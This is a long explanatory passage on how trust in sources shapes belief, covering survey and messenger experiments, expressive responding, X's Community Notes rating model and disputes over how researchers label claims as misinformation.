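Opinions of individual officials are also divided. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in 2025. KFF found that 64% of Republicans trusted him for reliable health information, compared with at most three in ten Democrats. In an August survey of 1,904 adults, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 38% were confident in Kennedy, 50% in Anthony Fauci, and 87% in their own doctor or nurse. KFF also found that large majorities in both parties trust their own doctors. Ben may well have a family doctor he would believe about the vaccine, but a survey limited to politicians, agencies and the media would not show this.

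### Competence, honesty and shared values

A single trust score combines several judgments. *‘Follow the science’* explains that researchers often distinguish a source's ability, integrity and benevolence (its concern for other people's interests). Benevolence is close to what Levy calls goodwill, which people often infer from shared values.

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study to separate these judgments. Between November 2022 and August 2023, the researchers asked 71,922 people 12 questions about four qualities of scientists. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, scientists averaged 4.02 for competence, 3.58 for integrity, 3.55 for benevolence and 3.33 for openness to other views. While 78% of people thought scientists were qualified to do important research, only 57% thought most scientists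 were honest. Another 31% chose the midpoint on honesty, and few called scientists dishonest.

In Germany, too, people trust scientists' expertise more than their motives. *An anchor in troubled times* reports that in November 2020, 71% agreed that a reason to trust scientists is that they are experts in their field, and 45% agreed that a reason is that they do research in the public interest.

Averaging the four qualities into one score would hide Ben's unusual combination of ratings. Suppose he gives the agency 5 for competence and 1 for honesty, while his neighbour, who thinks it is mediocre at everything, gives it 3 for both. Both average 3, but only Ben, who thinks the agency knows the truth and hides it, can treat its denial as a sign that the story is true. Cologna and colleagues' 12 questions form a scale with a reliability of 0.93, but that doesn't rule out people like Ben.

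The study is also a poor basis for ranking countries. Answers to its questions group together in the same way everywhere, but Cologna and colleagues could not confirm that a given score means the same thing in different countries. People in one country may be more willing to choose the top of a scale. Comparisons within a country avoid much of this problem. In most of the countries studied, there was no credible link between political orientation and trust in scientists. In some of the others, people on the right trusted scientists more, the opposite of the familiar pattern in North America. Cologna and colleagues suggest that the attitudes of political leaders may matter more than ideology.

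Even when people know the facts, whether they call a report true can depend on how honest they think its source is. For *The intentions of information sources*, researchers showed Americans real scientific findings together with invented news reports about them. For example, one finding was that unsafe abortion causes between 4.7% and 13.2% of maternal deaths worldwide, and the report on it said "up to 13.2%" of maternal deaths were due to abortion. Although people could see exactly how accurate each report was, they were more likely to call it false if they thought the outlet meant to deceive. Ana and Ben could therefore agree on every number in an agency press release and still disagree about whether the release was true.

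### Changing only the messenger

People don't always know how much a source influences them. Researchers can measure the influence by showing randomly chosen groups the same statement attributed to different sources. In *Endorsements vs. information*, Americans read in October 2020 about a hypothetical Covid vaccine and said how likely they were to get it. Some descriptions ended with an endorsement from someone such as the reader's own physician, Trump or Fauci. Others had no endorsement, so comparing the groups shows whether a name makes people more or less willing to get the vaccine. Separately, the researchers told only some people that the vaccine would also help to protect others.

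We can express the results of such an experiment as likelihood ratios. Suppose people like Ben give a claim a credence of 0.50 when they read it without a source, 0.70 when it comes from the podcast doctor and 0.40 when it comes from the agency. The doctor's name raises the odds from 1 to 2.33, which is a likelihood ratio of 2.33. The agency's name has a ratio of 0.67, so it counts against the claim. Someone who ticks "distrust" for the agency on a survey might react this way or might just ignore its name.

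Traberg, Harjani and colleagues (2024), in *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility*, attributed misleading headlines to real American news outlets or to no source. The nearly 7,700 liberals and conservatives in the analysis found a headline more reliable when it was attributed to an outlet on their own political side than when it had no source, but the effect was small (0.17 standard deviations). Attributing a headline to an outlet on the other side made no difference compared with giving no source, which suggests that on average people discount their opponents' media rather than believe the opposite of what they report.

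*Processing political misinformation* used true and false statements from Trump's first presidential campaign. Republicans who supported him believed a statement more when it was attributed to him, and Democrats believed it less.

Familiar outlets have track records, so a reader may trust one for its accuracy rather than its politics. To separate the two, Traberg and colleagues invented outlets and described them to 790 people as liberal or conservative, and as high or low in credibility. High credibility raised the perceived reliability of misleading headlines by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.44 for shared politics. When the outlet had low credibility, shared politics made no statistically significant difference.

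This result seems to count against Millar's claim that people let shared politics make up for a lack of competence. But the participants' only information about each outlet's credibility came from the researchers, and they had no reason to doubt it. In ordinary life, people argue about how credible a source is. Ben, for example, would want to know who paid for the ratings if a rating organisation told him that his podcast doctor had low credibility.

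### Endorsements from trusted politicians

Sophia Pink and colleagues (2021) tested how the messenger affected people's willingness to get a Covid vaccine. They showed 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans a video of Republican politicians endorsing vaccination, a video of Democratic politicians endorsing it, or a neutral video. Those who saw the Republicans reported vaccination intentions about 7% higher than those who saw the Democrats, and about 6% higher than those who saw the neutral video.

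Such experiments can also settle which of two conflicting self-reports to believe. Focus groups had suggested that the best way to persuade Republicans to get vaccinated was to avoid politics and have a health expert give them five facts, but polls suggested that Trump voters trusted Trump's medical advice more than experts'. Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, tested both approaches on 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Compared with a control group, those who watched Trump endorse the vaccine were 85% more likely to say they would get it rather than wouldn't. The expert's facts made no clear difference. The estimate is imprecise because the sample was small, and the messenger may not explain the whole effect because Trump and the expert said different things.

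Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, measured vaccinations rather than intentions. They made a 27-second advertisement from Trump's remarks in Fox News interviews and paid to show it on YouTube in about 1,000 randomly chosen counties in October 2021. They estimated that the advertisement led about 100 more people to get vaccinated in the average county that received it, at a cost of about a dollar per additional vaccination. However, the estimate was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. They also compared these counties with counties that got no advertisement, so the comparison can't show that another speaker would have done worse.

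The April 2021 randomised trial *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* found only mixed evidence that Trump was especially persuasive to conservatives, and a hint that Fauci was especially unpersuasive. Half of American adults had been vaccinated by then, so the remaining participants were more reluctant than those in earlier experiments. A trusted figure may have less influence on people who have already made up their minds, though Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that leaders' positions could shift partisans' opinions on many policies.

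These experiments show how much a name matters to a group on average. They can't show how much it matters to Ben on any one claim, because he can't read the claim for the first time both with the name and without it. A researcher could instead estimate how much the podcast doctor's name matters to Ben across many claims by giving him 40 health claims, attributing a random half of them to the doctor, and comparing his average credence in the two halves.

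### Inferring trust from what people rate as helpful

People's behaviour can also show whom they trust, without anyone having to ask them. The best-known attempt to use this is Community Notes, a system on the social media platform X. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. To decide which notes to show everyone, X looks for ones that appeal to people who usually disagree, which it works out from the ratings themselves. If X simply counted votes, the larger political camp among the raters could control which notes appear.

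Its basic model, a relative of the ideal-point models used for votes and surveys, predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here μ is a constant for all ratings, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful people find the note whatever their viewpoint. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single dimension. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs.

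Suppose μ is 0.1, every rater has an i_u of 0, and raters sit at either +1 or −1:

| | i_n | f_n | Predicted rating from raters at +1 | Predicted rating from raters at −1 | Average if nine raters in ten are at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Note B | 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.84 |

Note B delights one side and annoys the other. With nine raters in ten at +1, it averages 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.84, and easily wins a plain vote. But X ranks notes by i_n, on which Note A scores 0.45 and Note B only 0.10. (Real ratings count as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. Predictions can fall outside that range because the model just adds its terms together.)

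A computer estimates all these numbers together, matching the predictions to the actual ratings as closely as it can while keeping the numbers small. In the version X published, the penalty for a large i is five times the penalty for a large f, so i_n reflects only the part of a note's popularity that a shared viewpoint can't explain. Under X's published rule, a note normally needed at least five ratings and an i_n of at least 0.40 before everyone could see it. Note A would pass and Note B would fail. X has since added further models and checks.

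The dimension has no preset meaning and is whatever best explains why raters disagree. Paul Bouchaud and Pedro Ramaciotti (2025) compared it with separate estimates of users' ideology in 13 countries and found that it captured the main political division in each. They also concluded that the system, by design, fails to deal with the most polarising posts, because raters don't agree about them. A note saying that the agency's records show no hidden deaths could be accurate and still have the same outcome as Note B.

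Notes often cite sources, so the ratings are also evidence of which sources people on both sides accept. Kirill Solovev and Nicolas Pröllochs (2025) found that the odds of people judging a note helpful were 2.7 times higher if it linked to an outside source, and that links to strongly slanted sources on either side made notes seem less helpful. A note about the vaccine that cited life insurers might therefore be rated more helpful than one that cited the agency.

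Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that people reposted a misleading post 46% less after a note appeared on it. But the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) found that more than 90% of 1.76 million notes never reached the public. In simulations by Bao Tran Truong and colleagues (2025), between 5% and 20% of raters acting together could keep helpful notes from appearing. Such coordination would also make the notes less reliable as evidence of trust, since those raters' ratings would reflect what they wanted others to see rather than what they believed.

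Ben's f_u would indicate which camp he usually rates with, but not whom he trusts. A researcher could find that out by comparing his ratings with the model's predictions. If the model predicts that he will rate notes citing the agency 0.7 on average, but he rates them 0.2, he seems to distrust the agency more than other people with his general viewpoint do.

### Whether trust comes before belief

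Trust can change quickly. According to Adkins, the share of Republicans who rated the CDC's work excellent or good fell from 70% in 2019 to 16% in 2021, after the pandemic began. Among Democrats it fell from 65% in 2024 to 20% in 2026, after Kennedy had replaced the agency's leaders and narrowed its vaccine recommendations. Democrats' rating was 46 points above Republicans' in 2024 and 12 points below it in 2026. The Annenberg centre found that confidence in Fauci fell from 55% to 50% between April and August 2026. In late July he had invoked his right not to incriminate himself and declined to answer a Senate committee's questions.

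A 2024 measurement of trust would therefore be a poor guide to who believed the CDC in 2026. These changes also make it hard to regard trust in the agency as a fixed part of anyone's worldview. Some Democrats may have lost faith in the CDC because its new advice conflicted with what they already believed about vaccines.

This can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly. Ben began with a trust of 0.30 in the agency and a credence of 0.60 in the story. If he thinks an untrustworthy agency reports the opposite of the truth, its denial lowers his trust to 0.22. For a second man with the same trust but a credence of 0.30, the denial agrees with what he already thinks, and by the same calculation his trust rises to 0.50. A researcher who surveyed both men the next day would find that the one who believes the story trusts the agency less. The researcher could easily conclude that distrust had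 made him believe it, although the two men trusted the agency equally before the denial.

Experiments with unfamiliar sources avoid this problem, because people's earlier beliefs can't have affected their trust in them. In *When Do Sources Persuade?*, researchers invented a news outlet, gave randomly chosen people different accounts of its credibility, and later had them read op-eds attributed to it. The accounts affected people's trust in the outlet for up to ten days. There was some evidence that greater trust made its arguments more persuasive on partisan subjects, but not on a less political one. Trust can therefore affect opinion, though in this case it did so less reliably than their close correlation in surveys might suggest.

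An invented outlet is a weak substitute for someone Ben has listened to every morning for three years. With real figures, researchers can usually only measure trust before a claim appears and see whether it predicts who comes to believe it. Even then, Ben may have chosen the podcast doctor because he already distrusted the agency, and that distrust could have led him to believe the story without the podcast.

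## What surveys of belief in false claims really measure

Most of the evidence about who believes false claims comes from surveys and experiments in which researchers choose claims they have judged false and ask people whether they are true. People may answer insincerely, and the researchers may have misjudged the claim. If Ben ticks "true" beside the story of the hidden deaths only to annoy the researchers, his answer is not evidence of how his worldview affects his beliefs. If the agency is hiding deaths, the researchers have recorded a correct belief as an error.

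### Answers that people don't believe

Someone may call a false claim true in a survey to show support for a side, which researchers call expressive responding. Others do it as a joke or to mislead a pollster they dislike, and many people just guess. According to *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, political scientists widely accept that people often make up their answers on the spot instead of reporting an opinion they already have.

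These answers are usually hard to tell from sincere ones, but a dispute in January 2017 made it easier. Donald Trump's press secretary said the crowd at Trump's inauguration was the largest ever, although photographs showed a much larger one at Barack Obama's in 2009. Within days, Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said*, showed 1,388 American adults a photo of each crowd. They asked half the adults which photo came from which inauguration, and the other half which photo had more people in it.

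| Wrong answers | Trump voters | Clinton voters | Non-voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which photo is from which inauguration? | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| Which photo has more people? | 15% | 2% | 3% |

People could sincerely give the wrong answer to the first question. A Trump voter who had never seen the photos, but had heard and trusted the press secretary, had some reason to think that the photo with the larger crowd was Trump's. Rabb means this kind of belief when he says people believe what trusted figures tell them. But respondents didn't need to trust anyone to answer the second question, because they could see both crowds. If the 3% of non-voters who got it wrong were careless or joking, and the same share of Trump voters were too, then about 12% of Trump voters said something they could see was false. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky called such answers "participatory propaganda" in The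 Edge Media's *How Demagogues Harness Social Media*, which puts the share of Trump voters who chose the Trump photo at between 11% and 26%.

Levy reports that better-educated Republicans were more likely to choose the wrong photo, perhaps because they were more likely to recognise the pictures and know about the controversy. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain their answers well.

Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the experiment in October 2019 and found the same effect, though smaller. Dolan (2024), in *Expressive responding*, a news report on their study of 1,018 people, adds that strong Republicans chose the wrong photo more often than people who only leaned Republican. People who chose the wrong photo were more likely to agree that Obama was the Antichrist. Some may have been insulting Obama, and others may have been clicking at random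 or having fun.

When a belief is rare, a few jokers can substantially distort survey results. Levy mentions the blogger Scott Alexander's "lizardman constant", the roughly 4% of people who will tell a pollster that lizards run the world. Levy doubts that this share is constant, since it probably depends on who is asking and about what. Suppose 4% of people say yes to everything for fun, and 5% of the rest believe each of two unrelated conspiracy theories. Then 8.8% of respondents will appear to believe each theory, and the two beliefs will have a correlation of 0.43, even though serious respondents who believe one theory are no more likely than other serious respondents to believe the other. Some of the evidence that conspiracy beliefs go together could come from people who answer this way.

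Levy also thinks that people can be wrong about what they themselves believe. He adopts the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen's view that genuine beliefs respond to evidence and guide behaviour wherever they are relevant. In 2020 many people shared a theory that the furniture retailer Wayfair was selling trafficked children under the names of expensive cabinets. Levy suspects that people often enjoy such theories the way they enjoy ghost stories, and forget that they are pretending.

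This may be true of some of them, but in the AI conversations about conspiracy theories, people changed their minds mainly because of evidence. By Levy's own test, this is some sign that their beliefs were genuine.

### Paying for correct answers

Researchers can discourage insincere answers by paying people for correct ones. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues found that small payments narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions. In a second experiment they also paid people for answering "don't know". Without that option, someone who has no idea whether unemployment rose may guess whatever makes their party look better, and a researcher may mistake the guess for a belief.

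Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, studied the familiar finding that supporters of the president's party describe the economy as healthier than its opponents do. In two national surveys, both payments and an on-screen request to be accurate significantly reduced the difference. An earlier summary of the work, quoted in the Washington Monthly, put the reduction at about half.

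It is less clear why payment works. Suppose a researcher offers Ben two dollars for correctly stating how many people the vaccine has killed. If he had been exaggerating to make a point, he may now give the figure he believes. If he had no figure in mind, the money may make him think longer and remember things that count against his first guess. Or he may give the agency's figure, which he thinks is false, because he expects the researcher to mark it correct.

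If Ben was exaggerating, the unpaid survey overstated what his worldview had led him to believe. But he may have been making a quick guess from his low opinion of the agency, which is a process political scientists call congenial inference. In that case his worldview did shape his judgment, and he might make the same guess when deciding whether to vaccinate his children.

The largest review of these experiments suggests that insincerity and biased guessing account for only part of the disagreement between parties. *Partisan Expressive Responding* (Graham, 2026) reanalysed 44 American studies. The average difference between Democrats' and Republicans' answers was about 19% of the response scale. Payments, requests for honesty and similar methods reduced it to about 14%, so roughly three-quarters remained. Some of the methods may have been too weak to remove every insincere answer. Even without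 these methods, the two parties' average answers had a correlation of 0.81 across questions, so the parties usually agreed about which claims were more likely to be true.

Graham found little evidence that strong partisans or educated people gave more expressive answers in general, so the pattern among educated Republicans in the photo experiment may have been specific to that controversy. The effects were clear for the economy, guns and immigration, but there was little sign of them for Covid. Results on a single topic can also change over time. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, describes a later study suggesting that Americans' disagreements about the economy after the 2024 election may have been sincere.

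### Whether people really thought the election was stolen

Many commentators doubted that so many Republicans sincerely believed fraud had cost Trump the 2020 election. Graham and Yair tested this in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* (2022), using four online surveys conducted between November 2020 and September 2021, with almost 14,000 responses in all.

In one test, researchers gave some people a list of four statements, such as "I voted in the election", and asked only how many they agreed with. Others saw the same list with a fifth statement, that Biden had won only because of fraud. Since nobody had to say which statements they agreed with, people could answer truthfully without revealing to the researchers that they held an embarrassing belief or didn't share their party's belief. The average count was 1.17 for the shorter list and 1.46 for the longer one, which implies that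 about 28% of the whole sample agreed with the added statement.

Graham and Yair also let people bet on predictions that Trump's allies were making. In November 2020, respondents chose between a lottery ticket that could win $100 if Trump was president on 21 January and one that could win if Biden was. In July 2021, amid a rumour that evidence of fraud would return Trump to office by the end of August, a similar ticket could win $500. The bets avoid the problem with paying Ben for a correct answer, because people who distrusted the researchers could still see for themselves who was president.

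These are the results for Republicans. The first three rows use a scale from 0 (sure that Biden would have won anyway) to 1 (sure that fraud had decided the election).

| Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking people to say what they truly believe | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Also warning that some people give answers they don't believe | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| First letting people say whether electing Biden was a mistake | 0.51 | 0.51 |
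| Hiding the answer in a list | 55.0% | 52.7% |
| Betting that Trump would be president in January 2021 | 26.6% | 20.9% |
| Betting that Trump would return by August 2021 | 14.9% | 14.5% |

Only the November bet produced clear evidence of insincerity. About a fifth of the Republicans who predicted that Trump would stay in office seem not to have believed it, though some of them may have expected him to stay and taken the Biden ticket as consolation in case he didn't. Graham and Yair concluded that nearly everyone who said the election was stolen believed it. The published version, *Expressive Responding and Belief in 2020 Election Fraud* (2024), added another request for honesty and reached the same conclusion.

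No single test is very strong. The list method is imprecise, and could have missed insincerity among as many as 12% of Republicans. If each lottery had one winner, a ticket was worth only about ten cents. The July bet also concerned a rarer belief. While 55% of Republicans said that fraud had decided the election, only 15% expected Trump back by August, so the bet is little evidence about the other 40%. The conclusion is more convincing because tests with different weaknesses mostly support it.

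During and after the 2020 campaign, R. Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Erik Nisbet surveyed the same people eight times and included made-up claims criticising one side or the other. If people had answered to support their side, they would have said they believed the made-up claims about their opponents much more often than those about their own side. They tended to say they believed both about equally. The researchers took this as evidence that people mostly report real beliefs, according to *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, a summary from CCPP, Nisbet's research centre at Northwestern University.

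*Donald Trump and the Lie* draws on more than 20,000 survey responses from October 2020 to January 2021. The proportion of Republicans and independents who called the election fraudulent hardly changed, even after major political events. This stability is consistent with sincere belief, but steady loyalty to Trump could also have produced it.

People can sincerely say that a claim is true without being sure of it. Graham and Yair found that about half of those who said the election was stolen were confident of it, while the rest only thought it likely. The confident ones usually gave the same answer when asked again, which is unusual for false political claims. A worldview that makes fraud seem plausible might be enough to explain the less confident half's suspicions. To explain why the confident half were so sure, one would also have to know what they had heard about this election and from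 whom.

### Who decides that a claim is false

Rabb applied the phrase "subjective epistemologies" to people who believe disinformation. *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation* (Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad, 2024) argues that misinformation researchers have them too. According to the paper, the field has no reliable method for establishing that a claim is false, so researchers rely on their own judgment or on fact-checkers they trust. "Misinformation" can then come to mean whatever researchers find objectionable. If so, a finding that conservatives believe more misinformation might only mean that they believe more claims that researchers dislike.

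A few wrong labels can reverse a finding. Suppose a test has 20 claims labelled true and 20 labelled false, but four of the "false" ones are actually true. Conservatives and liberals each judge the other 36 claims correctly 80% of the time. Conservatives happen to have seen good evidence for the four mislabelled claims and accept them 80% of the time, while liberals accept them only 20% of the time. The test would then put liberals' accuracy at 80% and conservatives' at 74%, when the correct figures are the other way round.

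| | Score with the original labels | Score with the four labels corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 74% | 80% |
| Liberals | 80% | 74% |

With the original labels, conservatives seem worse at telling true claims from false ones, when they are actually better. The same could happen to liberals with another set of claims.

Uscinski and colleagues go further and criticise researchers for describing misinformation as "unambiguously false". If a claim were unambiguously false, they argue, nobody would believe it, because everyone would see that it was false. This confuses being false with being seen as false by everyone. If the last train leaves at 11:20, the claim that it leaves at 11:40 is unambiguously false, but a passenger who hasn't looked at the timetable can easily believe it. Uscinski and colleagues themselves say that truth is not self-evident, and if they are right, people can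 fail to notice even a clear falsehood.

They make a similar mistake about misleading content. They suggest that researchers who recognise a claim as misleading have presumably not been misled by it, and should therefore show that it misleads others. It is reasonable to ask for that evidence, but a claim can be misleading even if some people see through it. For example, a headline may give most readers the wrong idea even though anyone who reads the whole article can correct it.

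Other critics complain that researchers use the word "misinformation" for too many things. *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?* (Adams, Osman and colleagues, 2023) examined 149 articles from a range of disciplines. Most definitions involved some departure from an established truth, but researchers disagreed about how to establish that truth and whether the departure had to be deliberate. It also found only weak evidence that misinformation causes the harmful behaviour people blame on it.

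How a study defines misinformation can determine how much it finds. *Misinformed about misinformation* (Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw, 2024) points out that a study that counts only false stories from clickbait sites will find that most people see very little misinformation, while one that also counts slanted stories from well-known outlets will find a much larger problem. The two studies may seem to contradict each other even if both are accurate.

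In *Misinformation Mistakes*, the philosopher Winsberg objects to lumping together well-established and uncertain claims. He thinks everyone should be very confident that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has saved lives. But he says people treat doubting much less certain claims as the same kind of error as doubting that one. His example is the claim that every Covid vaccine was worthwhile for everyone, including healthy children who had already had the disease. He criticises the philosopher Paul Thagard, who wrote a book on misinformation, for saying that clinical trials had found the Covid vaccines effective at preventing the virus from spreading. According to Winsberg, the trials showed that the vaccines made the disease less severe. Winsberg is too sweeping himself when he adds that other evidence strongly suggests the vaccines don't prevent spread. Several studies in 2021 found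 that vaccinated people were less likely to infect others, at least for some months.

Ben's podcast doctor might say that the agency is hiding thousands of deaths, that the vaccine occasionally causes heart inflammation, and that officials exaggerated how long its protection lasts. The first claim could be false and the other two true. If a researcher measures belief in misinformation by counting how many of the three claims people accept, a listener who accepts only the two true ones will seem more misinformed than someone who has heard none of them.

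Lewandowsky, the historian Naomi Oreskes and others have defended misinformation research. Nieman Lab's *How big a threat does misinformation pose to democracy?* (2023) describes their argument that citizens need some shared knowledge, such as whether an election was fair, and that organised campaigns are undermining it. These campaigns have long tried to discredit scientists through harassment and complaints to their universities, and Lewandowsky and colleagues say misinformation researchers are now targets too. The Republican congressman Jim Jordan had issued sweeping subpoenas in an investigation of such researchers.

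This helps explain why some politicians attack the field, but it doesn't show that the field's labels are correct. Uscinski and his co-authors study misinformation themselves and include their own past work in the criticism. The defence is stronger where evidence of falsehood or deceit doesn't depend on a researcher's politics. For example, the memo about selling doubt came from the tobacco company itself, and Georgia's election officials confirmed Biden's 2020 win in the state by recounting the presidential ballots by hand.

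### How well the labels agree

Uscinski and colleagues also say that fact-checkers often disagree. The rate of disagreement depends on the claims and on how finely one divides the ratings. Chloe Lim (2018) found that two American fact-checkers, PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, seldom checked the same statements. When they did, they agreed fairly well about obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less about statements in between, such as those rated "half true". Sian Lee and colleagues (2023) matched 749 claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes had checked. After allowing for small differences between the rating scales, they found only one conflicting verdict.

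Both findings can be right, just as two teachers can agree about which essays deserve to fail and still disagree about whether another deserves a B or a B+. A study is therefore more reliable if it uses claims that fact-checkers rate as plainly true or plainly false, although its results may not apply to the half-truths people often hear in politics.

Fact-checkers could also agree because they share a bias. To address this, Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2021) compared professionals with politically balanced groups of ordinary Americans. Three fact-checkers researched 207 news articles that Facebook's systems had flagged for checking, and their ratings correlated with each other at about 0.6 on average. The ordinary Americans read only the headline and first sentence of each article, but the average rating of a small balanced group agreed with the fact-checkers' average about as well as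 the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

A group can do better than its members because their errors partly cancel. If 15 people each judge a claim correctly with probability 0.65, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right with probability 0.89. Political balance helps when Democrats and Republicans make opposite mistakes, an idea Community Notes also relies on. But if all 15 people have read the same mistaken article, asking all of them may be no better than asking one. A balanced group can protect a study from one-sided labels, but not from an error that both sides share.

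### Mistaken labels and relative truth

Even experts can mislabel a claim, but that doesn't make its truth depend on who is judging it. Adams and colleagues mention the example of Piltdown Man. In the 1910s Charles Dawson presented a jaw and teeth from Piltdown in England as remains of the "missing link" between apes and humans. In 1953 scientists showed that they were fakes. A survey in 1930 might have counted people who doubted Piltdown Man as misinformed, and it would have been wrong, because the remains were already fakes.

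Uscinski and colleagues warn that misinformation researchers might be wrong, and in doing so they too assume that there are facts to be wrong about. Their argument therefore supports humility about labeling claims true or false, but it doesn't support relativism.

They suggest that researchers could often avoid deciding what is true. A study could say that fact-checkers dispute the claims it asks about, or that the claims conflict with a scientific consensus, without calling them false. This would work well for a study of what causes beliefs, but it wouldn't be enough for a study of whether a correction makes people's beliefs more accurate, because the researchers would have to know which beliefs are accurate.

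### Testing whether a result depends on the labels

Researchers can label the same claims in several ways, for example with professional fact-checkers, original documents and a politically balanced group, and report how often the labels agree. If fact-checkers call Ben's story false, insurers' death records contradict it and a balanced group rejects it, shared political bias is less likely to explain the agreement. Researchers should also publish their reasons for each label so readers can challenge them.

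The choice of claims matters as much as the labels. A test of political bias should include similar numbers of true and false claims that suit each side, and these claims should seem equally plausible and familiar. Uscinski and colleagues suggest also asking about scientific conclusions that researchers may dislike. For example, a study that asks about climate change and vaccines could also ask whether approved genetically modified foods are as safe to eat as other foods.

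Researchers can then repeat the analysis with different labels, leave out disputed claims, and check whether the result depends on any one claim. In the example, leaving out the four mislabelled claims would have given conservatives and liberals the same score.

Some findings hold up under this kind of test. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election and found that conservatives shared far more links to low-quality news sites than liberals did. Conservatives still shared more when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites instead of experts, and when only Republicans rated them. The raters could all have been wrong about some of the sites, but bias among liberal researchers can't explain the difference. The study measured sharing, so it doesn't show that people believed what was in the links they shared.
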